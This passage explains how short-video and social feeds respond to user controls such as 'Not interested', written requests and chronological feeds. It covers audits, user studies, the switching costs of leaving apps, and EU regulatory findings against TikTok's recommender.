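In the main series, the researchers repeated the comparison five times for each subject, again with two copies skipping and two pressing the button. After 200 videos, one copy in each pair went back to watching the subject while the other kept skipping or pressing the button. If the first copy then received significantly more videos on the subject than the other, the researchers counted this as a "relapse".

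| Subject | Runs in which the button reduced the subject more than skipping did | Runs in which the subject returned after skipping | Runs in which it returned after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Skipping worked about as well as the "Not interested" button in the runs where the button didn't do better. The button had a clearer advantage in how long the correction lasted. The subject returned in 11 of 15 runs after skipping, but in only 5 of 15 after "Not interested".

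Part of that advantage may arise because an account that has nearly eliminated cooking from its feed has few cooking videos left to watch, and so fewer chances to show renewed interest. The statistical test was also strict enough that 12 betting videos for one copy and 4 for its twin would not have counted as a return. The table therefore can't show that a subject stayed away completely in the other runs.

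It isn't clear why betting came back less often than the other subjects. Betting videos were rare in the comparison feed, but so were fitness videos, which returned in four of the five runs after skipping.

Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that real users would see the same percentages. Their test accounts only watched, skipped and pressed one button, while people also like, comment, follow and report. Each account had a single interest and objected to it unusually persistently. None took up a new interest, though doing so might have helped push out the old one. A language model classified each video's subject from its text. In a check against human reviewers, it missed about a fifth of cooking videos, so the true shares for cooking were probably somewhat higher. TikTok could also change at any time how much the button counts.

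### Why people still say it doesn't work

Many users say their feed keeps showing them videos they have tried to get rid of. Vera and Ghosh interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users about this for *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search* (2025). One said a friend had borrowed their phone to search for a health topic, and videos tagged #antibiotics had appeared ever since. Another described five weeks of videos on a subject after a single search. A third deleted their account after failing to get rid of videos about perfect lifestyles. Vera and Ghosh call this "algorithmic persistence".

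Nine of these 14 people scrolled away quickly, while only two used "Not interested", the button that worked best in the audit. Both said the button was hard to find. TikTok puts it in the Share menu or behind a long press on the video.

Other tools blocked less than people wanted. One participant, tired of wedding videos, blocked seven words, including "marriage", "bride" and "bridesmaids". Videos with those words disappeared, but wedding videos with other hashtags kept coming. TikTok's newer filters for related words may have reduced this problem. Blocking accounts didn't remove a subject either, because the next video on it came from a different creator.

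Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. A fall from 30.5% to 4.75% is large, but about one in every 21 videos Carla sees would still be about dieting, perhaps several in an evening. Someone recovering from an eating disorder could reasonably call that a failure. Carla also has no duplicate account to compare with, so she can't tell how many diet videos the button prevented.

The interviews can't show how common these experiences are. Vera and Ghosh looked for people who could name something they were actively trying to avoid, so anyone who had solved the problem with one press of the button was unlikely to take part. The interviews took place between December 2022 and February 2023, and TikTok may have changed the button since.

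*Does This Button Work?* (2022), an older study of YouTube by Mozilla, agrees more with the interviews than with the TikTok audit. More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension. When they rejected a video, the extension sent YouTube one of several kinds of feedback or, for a control group, none. "Not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%, the most of any option, probably because YouTube can identify a channel's videos exactly but has to guess what a viewer disliked about a single video. A difference in method may partly explain why the results differ from the TikTok audit, whose scripted accounts objected to every video on their subject over a run of 200 videos, while Mozilla's volunteers used the button as they pleased.

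The fact that users like a control doesn't show that it works. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues gave people a social media feed with settings that either worked or had random effects. People were more satisfied when they had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't behave as they expected, they often blamed themselves.

### Asking in words

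Carla might get better results if she could explain what she objects to. Meta now accepts written requests on Instagram, Facebook and its text-based network Threads.

| Control | Launched | Where people write the request | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your Algorithm, on Instagram | December 2025 | Beside a list of the interests Instagram has inferred | No period given |
| Dear Algo, on Threads | February 2026 | In a public post | Three days |
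| Your Algo, on Threads | June 2026 | In a private request | One, three or seven days |
| Your Algorithm, on Facebook | October 2026 | In a chatbot prompt, or after pressing a feedback button | No period given |

People were already writing posts addressed to the algorithm, as a joke or a plea, but Threads had no way to treat them as instructions, according to TBPN Digest's *Connor Hayes on Threads' 'Dear Algo' feature, creator strategy* (2026), a summary of an interview with the head of Threads. Hayes turned the habit into a feature called Dear Algo. A user can now write "Dear Algo, show me more posts about podcasts", and anyone who reposts the request applies it to their own feed. Each request lasts three days. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants fewer posts about a television series until they catch up. Three days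 might be enough for that person, but Carla would have to renew her request about diets twice a week.

A public request also reveals something about the person making it, and few people would want to announce that they are trying to see fewer videos about gambling or weight loss. Four months later, Your Algo made requests private, which removed that obstacle.

Instagram's version comes closest to the editable list of inferred interests that Boeker and Urman proposed. It summarizes the topics Instagram has inferred that a person cares about, and lets them add or remove topics. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), the feature has since spread from Reels to the Explore page and the main feed, and a change in one place applies to all three. Some recommended posts also carry a label, such as "From Running", that shows which interest the post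 came from and lets viewers change that interest on the spot. These labels give users the information Ben lacked when he had to guess why a video appeared.

In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter doing an early test of the feature added "snowboarding" and soon found that the first clip in Reels carried that label, but the clip showed freestyle skiing. When the reporter asked for fewer ads, Instagram returned an error.

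On Facebook, users can make written requests to change their recommendations in both the main feed and Reels. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested". This could let a user explain what the button alone can't convey, such as that she dislikes diet advice but enjoys the presenter's recipes. Facebook says recommendations then "update in real time", but it hasn't published measurements of how many unwanted posts the change removes or how long they stay away.

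### How a sentence changes the feed

A recommender cannot directly compare the words "fewer diet videos" with Carla's embedding, but a language model can help connect the two. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, described the idea in a June 2026 essay reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*. The model names a cluster of posts with similar embeddings, for example "men's fashion". Instagram can then show people their inferred interests in words and let them respond the same way.

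The software also has to interpret the request. "Keep the recipes but lose the diets" gives opposite instructions about two subjects. In its announcement, Meta says language models can take in "the interests, context, and intent" behind such a sentence (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches 'Your Algorithm' on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). On Threads, typing "Dear Algo" produces a tagged request that other software can read. Hayes thinks the feature works better than it would have five years ago because language models can identify what a post is about much more precisely. Hayes used the feature to block posts about the NFL, the American football league, for three days and said it worked cleanly.

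Meta hasn't explained how the software changes the feed after interpreting the request. It could retrieve different candidates, adjust videos' scores in the value formula, or filter out everything that matches. These choices would give Carla very different amounts of control, because a diet video with a lowered score could still reach the top.

*Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (2025) describes a way for customers to correct a shopping feed with written commands. One language model, the parser, turns the customer's command into a structured list of likes and dislikes. Another, the planner, then decides which tools to apply, such as a filter that removes items or a component that lowers their scores. The paper reports that the system improved customer satisfaction and business results in live tests, but those results don't show whether customers stopped seeing what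 they had rejected.

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, describe every step of a tool for YouTube Shorts. Compass is a browser extension that works on top of YouTube's recommender without access to its internals. A user enters a subject and chooses "See More" or "Avoid". The tool then proceeds as follows:

1. A language model expands the subject into a short description of what it covers. "Scientific fun facts" might include clips about surprising natural phenomena.
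2. Because YouTube loads upcoming videos in advance, Compass can examine them before the viewer arrives. Another model writes a description of each one from its title, other text and three still images.
3. Compass turns both descriptions into embeddings and calculates how similar they are.
4. If the similarity passes a threshold, the video counts as a match. If it is close to the threshold, Compass may ask the viewer.

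Suppose the threshold is 0.60. A volcano clip that scores 0.75 for "scientific fun facts" is a match. A clip about human culture that scores 0.58 is an uncertain match, so Compass asks whether the viewer wants more like it. If the viewer says yes, Compass expands the description to include facts about human culture.

The Compass tool removes videos that match an "Avoid" request. When a user asks to "See More" of a subject and fewer than 6% of the videos from the past 48 hours match, it searches YouTube for that subject in a background tab, then plays and likes some of the results. YouTube's recommender treats this as the user's own behaviour. If that doesn't work well enough, Compass inserts matching videos directly into the feed.

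Barua and colleagues tested Compass for ten days with 15 people, most aged 18 to 24. Eight used the full tool. The other seven used a version that accepted the same kind of requests and removed unwanted subjects automatically in the same way, but tried to steer YouTube only when someone created a request or pressed a button on a settings page.

| Average per person | Full version | Settings-page version |
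|---|---|---|
| Share of the feed that matched "See More" requests | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on matching videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Times the person refined a request | 11.5 | 0.14 |

The full version also made people feel significantly more in control. The two versions did not differ significantly for subjects people wanted to avoid, as one would expect, since both removed matching videos automatically.

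These results show the value of continuous upkeep more than any understanding of what people want. The full version simulated viewing more than three times as often and inserted 107 videos directly, so it was bound to raise the share of matching videos. The group with the settings page could have triggered more simulations but averaged fewer than two. One participant forgot the system existed, describing it as "out of sight, out of mind". The study was also small and recruited through personal connections and word of mouth. But the low use of the settings page is consistent with how rarely Vera and Ghosh's participants used TikTok's less visible controls. Instagram seems to have noticed the same problem. In June 2026, Mosseri showed prototypes that would let people open Your Algorithm by pulling down on the feed or swiping up on a reel, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make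 algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026).

### Should an instruction be a rule or a signal?

Trattner, who studies news recommenders, imagines someone whose friend is being tested for a serious illness. For two weeks, they read about the disease and watch videos on new treatments. The test results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing videos about the illness. If the person then asks for no more of them, Trattner thinks the request should hold for a stated time, even if the person reads one related article out of curiosity.

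Meta combines written requests on Facebook with its existing signals, so behaviour can still pull the other way. The earlier formula for online training shows how this could happen. Suppose Carla's request lowers the predicted chance that she will finish a diet video from 50% to 27%, which means setting her number to −1. With the same learning rate of 0.5, the system then updates it each time she finishes one:

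| Diet videos finished since the request | Predicted chance that she finishes the next one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 50% |

Watching three diet videos on a bad evening would cancel Carla's request, and she would get no notice. If the request were a rule, watching them could still raise her predicted interest, but the filter would keep removing diet videos until the date she had chosen.

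Meta has also made it harder to tell an instruction from ordinary behaviour. Since December 16, 2025, it has used conversations with its AI features as "another signal" for recommendations (Meta, 2025). If Ana asks the assistant for help with a speech for her cousin's wedding, she may get wedding videos she didn't ask for.

The main argument for adaptive controls is that people change their minds and forget their settings. A ban on pottery videos could outlast Carla's irritation with them by years, and she would never see the video that might have revived her interest. When the scripted TikTok accounts went back to watching a subject they had rejected, showing them more of it was arguably the right response. TikTok can't tell a lapse from a change of mind, and the button came with no promise to keep the subject away for any set time.

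An expiry date answers much of this objection. Carla could pause diet videos for a month, and the system could then ask whether to continue the pause. Compass suggests another answer. Barua and colleagues argue for continuous adjustment because preferences evolve, but when a person's behaviour suggests a new preference, Compass proposes it and waits for the person to accept. It also counteracts the drift that ordinary watching causes. A system can therefore keep learning without overriding a request just because the person finished a video.

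Vaguely defined subjects are a more serious difficulty. A platform can exactly enforce a rule about one account or word, but a Threads user can also ask for "less stressful news", which doesn't specify exactly which posts count. A strict filter might remove an election result the person needed to know about, while a lenient one would let through much of what they wanted to avoid.

Classifiers make errors even on a fairly clear subject such as cooking. Suppose a platform tried to ban cooking videos completely, using a classifier like the one in the TikTok audit, which missed about a fifth of them. If 90 of the 200 videos in a feed were about cooking, about 18 would get through, or 9% of the 200. The accounts that pressed "Not interested" did better than that without any ban. Newer language models would probably miss fewer, especially if they could examine the video as well as its text, but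 the example shows why a ban isn't always more effective than pressing "Not interested". The two would also work well together, since a filter could remove the videos it recognised and pressing "Not interested" would make the others rarer.

A pause needs both a filter and a revised estimate of Carla's interest for another reason. If the filter hides diet videos for a month but the estimate stays the same, the videos could return in full as soon as the month ends.

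Trattner accepts that softer requests can remain adaptive. An app could treat "show me less of this" as a signal and "don't show me this for a month" as a rule, as long as it makes the difference clear. This arrangement seems better because a person who chooses a fixed period has already decided that whatever they watch during it shouldn't count, and a mistake does little harm if they can lift the pause at any time. The European Commission's voluntary guidelines on protecting minors similarly recommend that feedback have lasting effects.

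Researchers could use duplicate accounts to check whether a platform follows such a rule. They could pause a subject for one month on two copies, have one of them search for the subject and watch several videos about it, and see whether recommendations on that subject returned early. They would need a third copy with no pause to measure how much the pause had reduced those recommendations.

Unfollowing an account already works much like Trattner's rule, because it stays in effect whatever the user watches. Mosseri writes that following "used to be a meaningful tool" for users to shape their experience, but quietly stopped working as recommendations took over the main feed. The Next Web reports that even with Your Algorithm, Instagram users still want a chronological feed of the people they follow.

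## Switching to another feed or another platform

Instead of correcting the feed that keeps showing her diet videos, Carla could switch to another feed in the same app, use one that somebody else has built, or move to a different app.

### Other feeds in the same app

Instagram's Following feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*. A Favorites feed narrows this to accounts the user has chosen. TikTok also has a Following tab, and in August 2023 it announced that users in Europe could turn off personalisation (TikTok, 2023). With personalisation off, the For You feed shows videos that are popular locally or worldwide, much like a new user's feed.

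Either option would replace Carla's current feed rather than adjust it. With personalisation off, she would lose the bread videos along with the diet videos, and she would still see a diet video if it were popular enough. A Following feed would keep the diet videos out only if nobody she follows posts them.

Date order also favours whoever posts most. Suppose Ana follows 30 friends who each post once a week and five brands that each post four times a day. The friends produce 30 posts a week and the brands 140, so brands fill 82% of the feed. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, made this objection in September 2026, saying chronological feeds get "overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers". The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* accepts the point but argues that Instagram helped cause the problem, because its ranked feed rewarded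 professional accounts for posting so often. Limiting each account to one post a day would also help Ana, without any profiling.

These feeds have often been hard to find. Instagram put its chronological option behind the logo at the top of the screen, and Facebook put its own in a separate menu, according to Neowin's *Meta must stop forcing algorithmic feeds on users, court rules*. Both apps also went back to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened them or moved between sections, according to Fabbri (2026) in *Ineffective by design*, so users had to switch again each time.

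A Dutch court ordered Meta to change this, and since January 2026 most users in the Netherlands have had a lasting choice between the profiled feed and a chronological feed of accounts they follow. Bits of Freedom (2026), the digital rights group that brought the case, notes that users elsewhere in Europe did not get the change. Comparing how many people use the chronological feed in the Netherlands and in Belgium would show how much the old design discouraged its use.

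There are few figures on how often people switch feeds. The Next Web calls European uptake "modest" but gives no number, and in August 2025 the European Commission was still looking for contractors to study the question. The best figure comes from X, where 24% of about 5,000 active American users in a 2023 study were already using the chronological feed, although the algorithmic one was the default. On TikTok, the tab for friends' videos gets only about 1% of users' time.

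Many more people say they want such a feed. In a 2024 YouGov poll of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland, 61% wanted platforms to stop profiling users by default and 9% opposed this. The campaign group People v. Big Tech commissioned the poll with two partner organisations. The poll question described a feed based on what "users themselves decide they want to see", which is more appealing than a list of brands' posts in date order. The poll therefore probably overstates demand for the feeds that exist.

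Some of the gap may come from defaults. An Australian proposal would require platforms to notify all users that they can choose their default feed (Associated Press, *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out*, 2026). Most of the experts cited in Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026) would have preferred the algorithm to stay off until a user asks for it.

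### What happened when people switched

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election. Some consenting Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed for three months, while others kept the usual one. Users given the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there.

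Guess and colleagues found that the new feeds showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil language on Facebook. These changes did not detectably affect people's political attitudes or their hostility toward the other party.

Mosseri has described a similar drop in use, saying that engagement can fall by as much as 50% without ranking and that satisfaction falls too. In earlier remarks quoted by Social Media Today, he said that Instagram had tested a following-only feed several times. Some people were happy with it and many forgot they were in it, but on average they used Instagram less and reported being less satisfied over time. Their friends then received fewer likes and messages, and began to use the app less too.

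The fall in use alone doesn't show that anyone was worse off, since people can be happier with shorter sessions. The fall in satisfaction is a more serious objection to chronological feeds, because people reported it themselves. However, Mosseri didn't say what happened to regret or wellbeing, and a test of one simple following-only feed doesn't show how much people would like a better-designed one.

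The study that found 24% of users on X's chronological feed also measured the effects of turning the algorithm on for people who had not been using it and off for people who had. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 people to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on it.

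| Outcome | Effect of turning the algorithm on (percentage points) | Effect of turning it off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
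| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of turning the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of turning it off were. The group whose algorithm was turned off was three times as large as the other, so a small sample can't explain the lack of significant effects there. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

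Gauthier and colleagues think the last row of the table explains the other rows. X's algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some of them followed those activists. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so it would keep showing the activists' posts after the algorithm was turned off. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not switched. This could also explain the 2020 result, because Guess and colleagues removed the algorithm only for people who had already used it.

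The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, because no participant had the algorithm turned on for seven weeks and then off again. The researchers compared two different groups, and people who had actively chosen a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithmic one than other users. The opinion shifts also came mainly from Republicans and independents and reflect what X was promoting in 2023.

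### From text to short video

These results apply only partly to short video. On X, an old influence can survive in the list of followed accounts, which users can read and edit. On TikTok, followed accounts supplied only about 10% of viewing in the donated histories, so much more of the influence lies in the interest profile. Turning personalisation off sets that profile aside, but if Carla later turned it on again, the diet videos could return unless TikTok had deleted her history in the meantime.

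The drop in use would probably be larger too. On Facebook in 2020, a chronological feed still contained many of the posts people would have seen anyway, whereas a TikTok user who turns off personalisation loses nearly everything the app had picked for them. Political attitudes on X are a poor guide to whether a teenager's ideas about dieting would recover. To find out, a platform could turn personalisation off for a random group of users, turn it back on after two months, and compare their viewing and survey answers with everyone else's.

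### Feeds made by someone else

Carla might prefer a personalised feed that somebody other than the platform controls. Bluesky, a mostly text-based network similar to the old Twitter, has allowed this since 2023. Anyone with a server can publish a custom feed there. If a potter builds one for pottery, it works like this:

1. The potter's server reads Bluesky's public stream of new posts, likes and follows, and keeps the posts about pottery.
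2. When Ben opens the feed, Bluesky sends the server a request that identifies him.
3. The server returns an ordered list of post identifiers, which can be the same for everyone or tailored to Ben.
4. Bluesky fetches those posts, leaves out any from accounts Ben has blocked, and displays the rest.

If the potter starts promoting a friend's shop, Ben can switch to another pottery feed and keep his account, his followers and the app, without having to persuade anyone to move with him. Bluesky shows that a network can separate ranking from hosting, at least for short public posts.

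Custom feeds would be harder to build for video. A feed builder can sort text posts by their words, but to sort videos they would need the files themselves or the platform's own analysis of the images and sound. They would also need to know what people watch, and watch time on a video app is private. Likes are public on Bluesky, but TikTok users like only about one in eight of the videos they view, so a builder who saw only likes would have no direct evidence about the rest.

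Watch time can reveal an illness or an eating disorder, so sharing it would create a privacy problem. Carla could agree to share her own record, but good recommendations also depend on the records of many other people, each of whom would have to agree.

Someone would also have to pay for an outside feed. The platform stores and streams the videos and earns its money from advertising, while the feed's builder needs servers fast enough to answer each request. Users could pay a subscription, or the platform could share its advertising income. But if the feed worked as Carla hoped and she spent less time watching, there would be less income to share, so the platform has a reason to refuse.

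A more limited arrangement would avoid most of these problems. The platform would still retrieve the videos and make the predictions, and the outside organisation would supply only the weights in the value formula. The organisation could, for example, triple the weight of a like without seeing anyone's viewing record. But it couldn't add a good video that retrieval had missed, or reward anything the platform didn't predict, such as whether Carla would later be glad she had watched.

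Browser extensions can re-rank a feed without the platform's agreement. Compass did this for YouTube Shorts, and researchers used another extension to move hostile posts up or down on X. These extensions work in a web browser, but many people watch short videos in a phone app. A redesign of the site can also break the extensions.

### What holds people to an app

Friends make it hard for users to leave a social-graph platform. If Ana leaves Facebook, her ten friends don't come with her, and each of them has ten or more other friends to consider. Better features alone can't solve this, because Ana would find none of her friends on the new app.

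Ben could leave TikTok without consulting anyone. He would lose the profile TikTok has built, but an established rival could build a useful one quickly. Most of the scripted gaming and food accounts needed less than two hours of viewing. Real people give weaker signals, so Ben might need a few evenings.

A new company couldn't do the same, even with identical software. Three finished cooking videos revealed so much about Carla only because the platform already had data on other viewers. A start-up has no such data until it has an audience. It also needs enough pottery videos to keep Ben watching. It helps that creators can post the same clip on several apps, but they have little reason to post on one that nobody watches. An interest graph therefore lets users move easily between large platforms but makes it hard for a small platform to compete with them.

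Most people can switch platforms without opening a new account. In an experiment on TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024), only 6 of the 371 TikTok users and 17 of the 235 Instagram users had no other social media account. For people who already have another account, leaving an app mostly means spending their time elsewhere.

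Evidence presented in FTC v. Meta showed that TikTok and YouTube gained when people cut back on Facebook or Instagram. Bursztyn and colleagues cite estimates that the largest share of the time people cut from a social media app goes to offline activities or other things online. Both findings can be true, because an app can gain a lot relative to its usual share of phone time but pick up only a small part of the freed hours.

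### When people would rather everyone left

Bursztyn and colleagues studied whether people use these apps because they like them or because everyone else is there. In the summer of 2023, they asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks. The students' answers to a series of yes-or-no offers narrowed the amount to a $20 range. A computer would set any actual payment at random, so students who asked for more than they needed could not raise the payment and might miss a deal they would have accepted.

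The researchers then described a larger study in which all participating students at the same university would deactivate their accounts. They asked what each student would need in order to stay off the platform once the others had been asked to leave, and then whether the student wanted the joint deactivation to happen.

| What would happen for four weeks | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
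|---|---|---|
| Only this student deactivates | Would need to receive $55 | Would need to receive $47 |
| This student deactivates after the others have been asked to | Would need to receive $39 | Would need to receive $37 |
| All participating students deactivate together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first and last rows seem to contradict each other, but a little arithmetic reconciles them. Count a campus without TikTok as worth $0 to a student. Let a be the value of using TikTok while the others use it, and b the value of being off it while they stay on:

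a − b = 55 and a = −24, so b = −79

The average student is $24 worse off using TikTok than if nobody on campus had it, but keeps using it because being the only one without it would leave them $79 worse off. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. For Instagram, the two losses are $6 and $53. Students who didn't use TikTok wanted it gone even more. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the experiment, reports that including them raises the average amount students would pay to rid the campus of TikTok from $24 to $43.

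Users differed widely around these averages. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for the joint deactivation. The median Instagram user would have accepted it only for about $10, so Instagram's average is negative because a minority would have paid relatively large amounts.

The researchers asked students who would prefer a world without the app why they still used it. On Instagram, 76% mentioned a fear of missing out and 11% mentioned addiction. On TikTok, the figures were 40% and 33%. This is roughly what we would expect if friends matter more in keeping people on Instagram and the feed matters more on TikTok. But 40% is still high for an app people can use without friends, perhaps because students talk about the same videos and trends. Someone who moved from TikTok to Reels might still keep up with many of those. The trap therefore gives people more reason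 to keep watching short videos than to stay with one app.

The middle row of the table suggests that an agreement to leave together might not last. Even with the others gone, the average TikTok user would want $39 to stay off. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students may enjoy being among the few with access. If so, each student would be tempted to go back, and once enough had, the rest would have to follow or be left out.

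The dollar amounts are less certain than the general pattern. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. About seven in ten of the users were women. The joint deactivation never took place because the researchers didn't recruit the required two-thirds of students at any university. Participants in the Instagram study had put the chance of recruiting that many at 45%. A hypothetical question gave a lower figure for TikTok, with only 33% of its users preferring a world without it. But students asked the same questions about map apps wanted to be paid even for a joint deactivation, so the method doesn't automatically make people want to abolish an app.

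### Taking a profile along

Data portability, the ability to take personal data from one service to another, is meant to make leaving easier. It does little for Ana, because a file with her friends' names doesn't move her friends to the new service. It might save Ben the few evenings it takes to train a new feed, if the file contained data that a rival service could use.

Ben's embedding wouldn't work on a rival platform, because its numbers have meaning only inside the model that learned them. In the first example, Ben's embedding was (0.9, 0.1) and the pottery clip's was (0.8, 0.2). A rival's model might store the same tastes in the opposite order, with pottery at (0.2, 0.8) and football at (0.9, 0.1). If the rival imported Ben's numbers unchanged, pottery would score 0.26 and football 0.82, so its feed would show Ben football.

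A record of what Ben watched and liked is more useful, because the rival platform can run it through its own model. The platform would first have to work out what each video was about, and some videos would no longer be available. In the donated TikTok records, about one in six were unavailable.

The files also vary in quality. *Setting the Course but Forgetting to Steer* (2026) used bots and donated data to check the copies that TikTok, Instagram and YouTube give people who request their data under EU law. TikTok's were more consistent and complete than the others, which had notable shortcomings. A survey of 400 people indicated that the files were also much harder to understand than the law allows. The audit didn't test whether a rival platform could build a good feed from them.

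Even a perfect file might not help Ben much, because a large platform can quickly learn his tastes from scratch. It would help a small company more, especially if many people brought their histories at once, because those histories would begin to supply the data about other viewers that the company lacks. Carla might do better to leave her file behind, since a new app would then start with no record of the diet videos. It would soon learn about them, though, if she watched one to the end on another bad evening.

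## What the law requires and what outsiders can check

Carla has to do the work herself if she wants to correct her feed, leave it or take her viewing history elsewhere. Lawmakers in several countries have moved some of that work to the platforms. Their rules require companies to explain a recommender, offer a second feed, reduce harm, change what minors see by default or, in TikTok's case, sell part of the business.

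The broadest of these laws is the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which include TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube.

### Explaining the feed

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, and any ways users can change them. Platforms must name the most important criteria and explain why some matter more than others, but they don't have to publish the weights. A company can tell users that watch time is important without saying how many seconds outweigh one press of "Not interested".

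China has regulated recommendation algorithms since March 2022. Companies must tell users the basic principles behind their recommendations, and must file details with the government about any algorithms that could influence public opinion.

### Turning the profile off

Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. In EU law, profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their interests. A feed of locally popular videos and a date-ordered feed of followed accounts both meet this requirement, because neither needs an estimate of what the user likes.

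The article lets Carla opt out of recommendations based on her profile, but it doesn't give her a way to correct that profile. Trattner notes that neither Article 27 nor Article 38 imposes a general duty to offer a full reset.

The Chinese rules go further on paper. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations and choose or delete the tags that describe their interests. Deleting tags suits a system that stores labels, but modern feeds rely largely on embeddings. If Carla deleted a tag called "dieting", the numbers shaped by her viewing could stay the same. For the deletion to work, the company would also have to filter out videos on the subject or keep the diet videos she had watched out of the model's input. Platforms must also promote "mainstream values", so the rules increase the government's control over feeds as well as the user's.

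Australia's proposed off switch comes with a notice to every user, which should help people who would never find the option in a menu. Carla would still have to choose between a feed that uses the diet videos to pick recommendations and one that doesn't use her interest in baking either.

### The European case against "rabbit holes"

Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms to assess the serious risks their services create, including how their recommenders contribute to them. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces both articles.

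In 2026 the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok. These are formal accusations, which TikTok can answer before the Commission decides whether it broke the law.

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission summarises its preliminary February findings on infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and that people could easily dismiss its screen-time tools. It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender. Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026) reported that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

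The July findings concerned who can see minors' accounts. A Commission spokesperson said that children aged 13 to 15 could easily make a private account public, and that anyone on the internet could see the private accounts of 16- and 17-year-olds (McNeil, 2026, *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book*). TikTok said it would review the findings and keep working with the Commission.

The third set, published on November 6, concerns the central mechanism of an interest-based feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* argues that the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it For You recommends, and that this can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission provisionally found that TikTok had neither properly assessed this risk nor taken effective measures against it.

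Investigators deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules. Officials told reporters that a clip of what someone eats in a day may be harmless, but hundreds of similar ones can damage a viewer's mental health (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). The evidence they described included internal TikTok documents and data, and about 20,000 videos they had studied with mental health and design specialists.

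The Commission rejected each of TikTok's main safeguards. TikTok tries to break up runs of similar videos, a practice it calls dispersion, but the Commission found that this doesn't reduce repetition enough. Officials said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "Not interested" stops working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the press release as saying that the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of users' "choice to see less of certain content".

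The Northeastern audit of TikTok's controls only partly supports this. One press of the button had more effect than a full view of the same video, which is the reverse of what the Commission describes. But when the account started watching the unwanted subject again, it came back in a third of the runs. The audit covered a few hundred videos per account, too few to show whether the button loses its effect over months.

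#### What TikTok's own risk report measured

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk report. In the report, TikTok accepts that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm wellbeing even when every video follows the rules. It rates the risk medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

Isola's main objection is that TikTok's evidence doesn't measure the effect of the safeguard, dispersion. TikTok supported the lower rating partly with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules. The removal figures would be the same whether Carla saw four permitted diet videos in an evening or 40.

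The single rating also covered a whole category of risks, from long sessions to social comparison, so outsiders cannot tell how TikTok scored repeated recommendations alone. TikTok did not say how much repetition it tolerates. It reported how many people used the user controls, but not whether unwanted videos became rarer as a result. A better measure would be the share of users who receive, for example, more than 20 videos on one sensitive theme in a day, with and without dispersion.

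#### What the Commission wants changed

The Commission suggests relying more on explicit preferences, disabling viewing time as an indicator for recommendations, making the controls easier to find and use, and testing the algorithm regularly.

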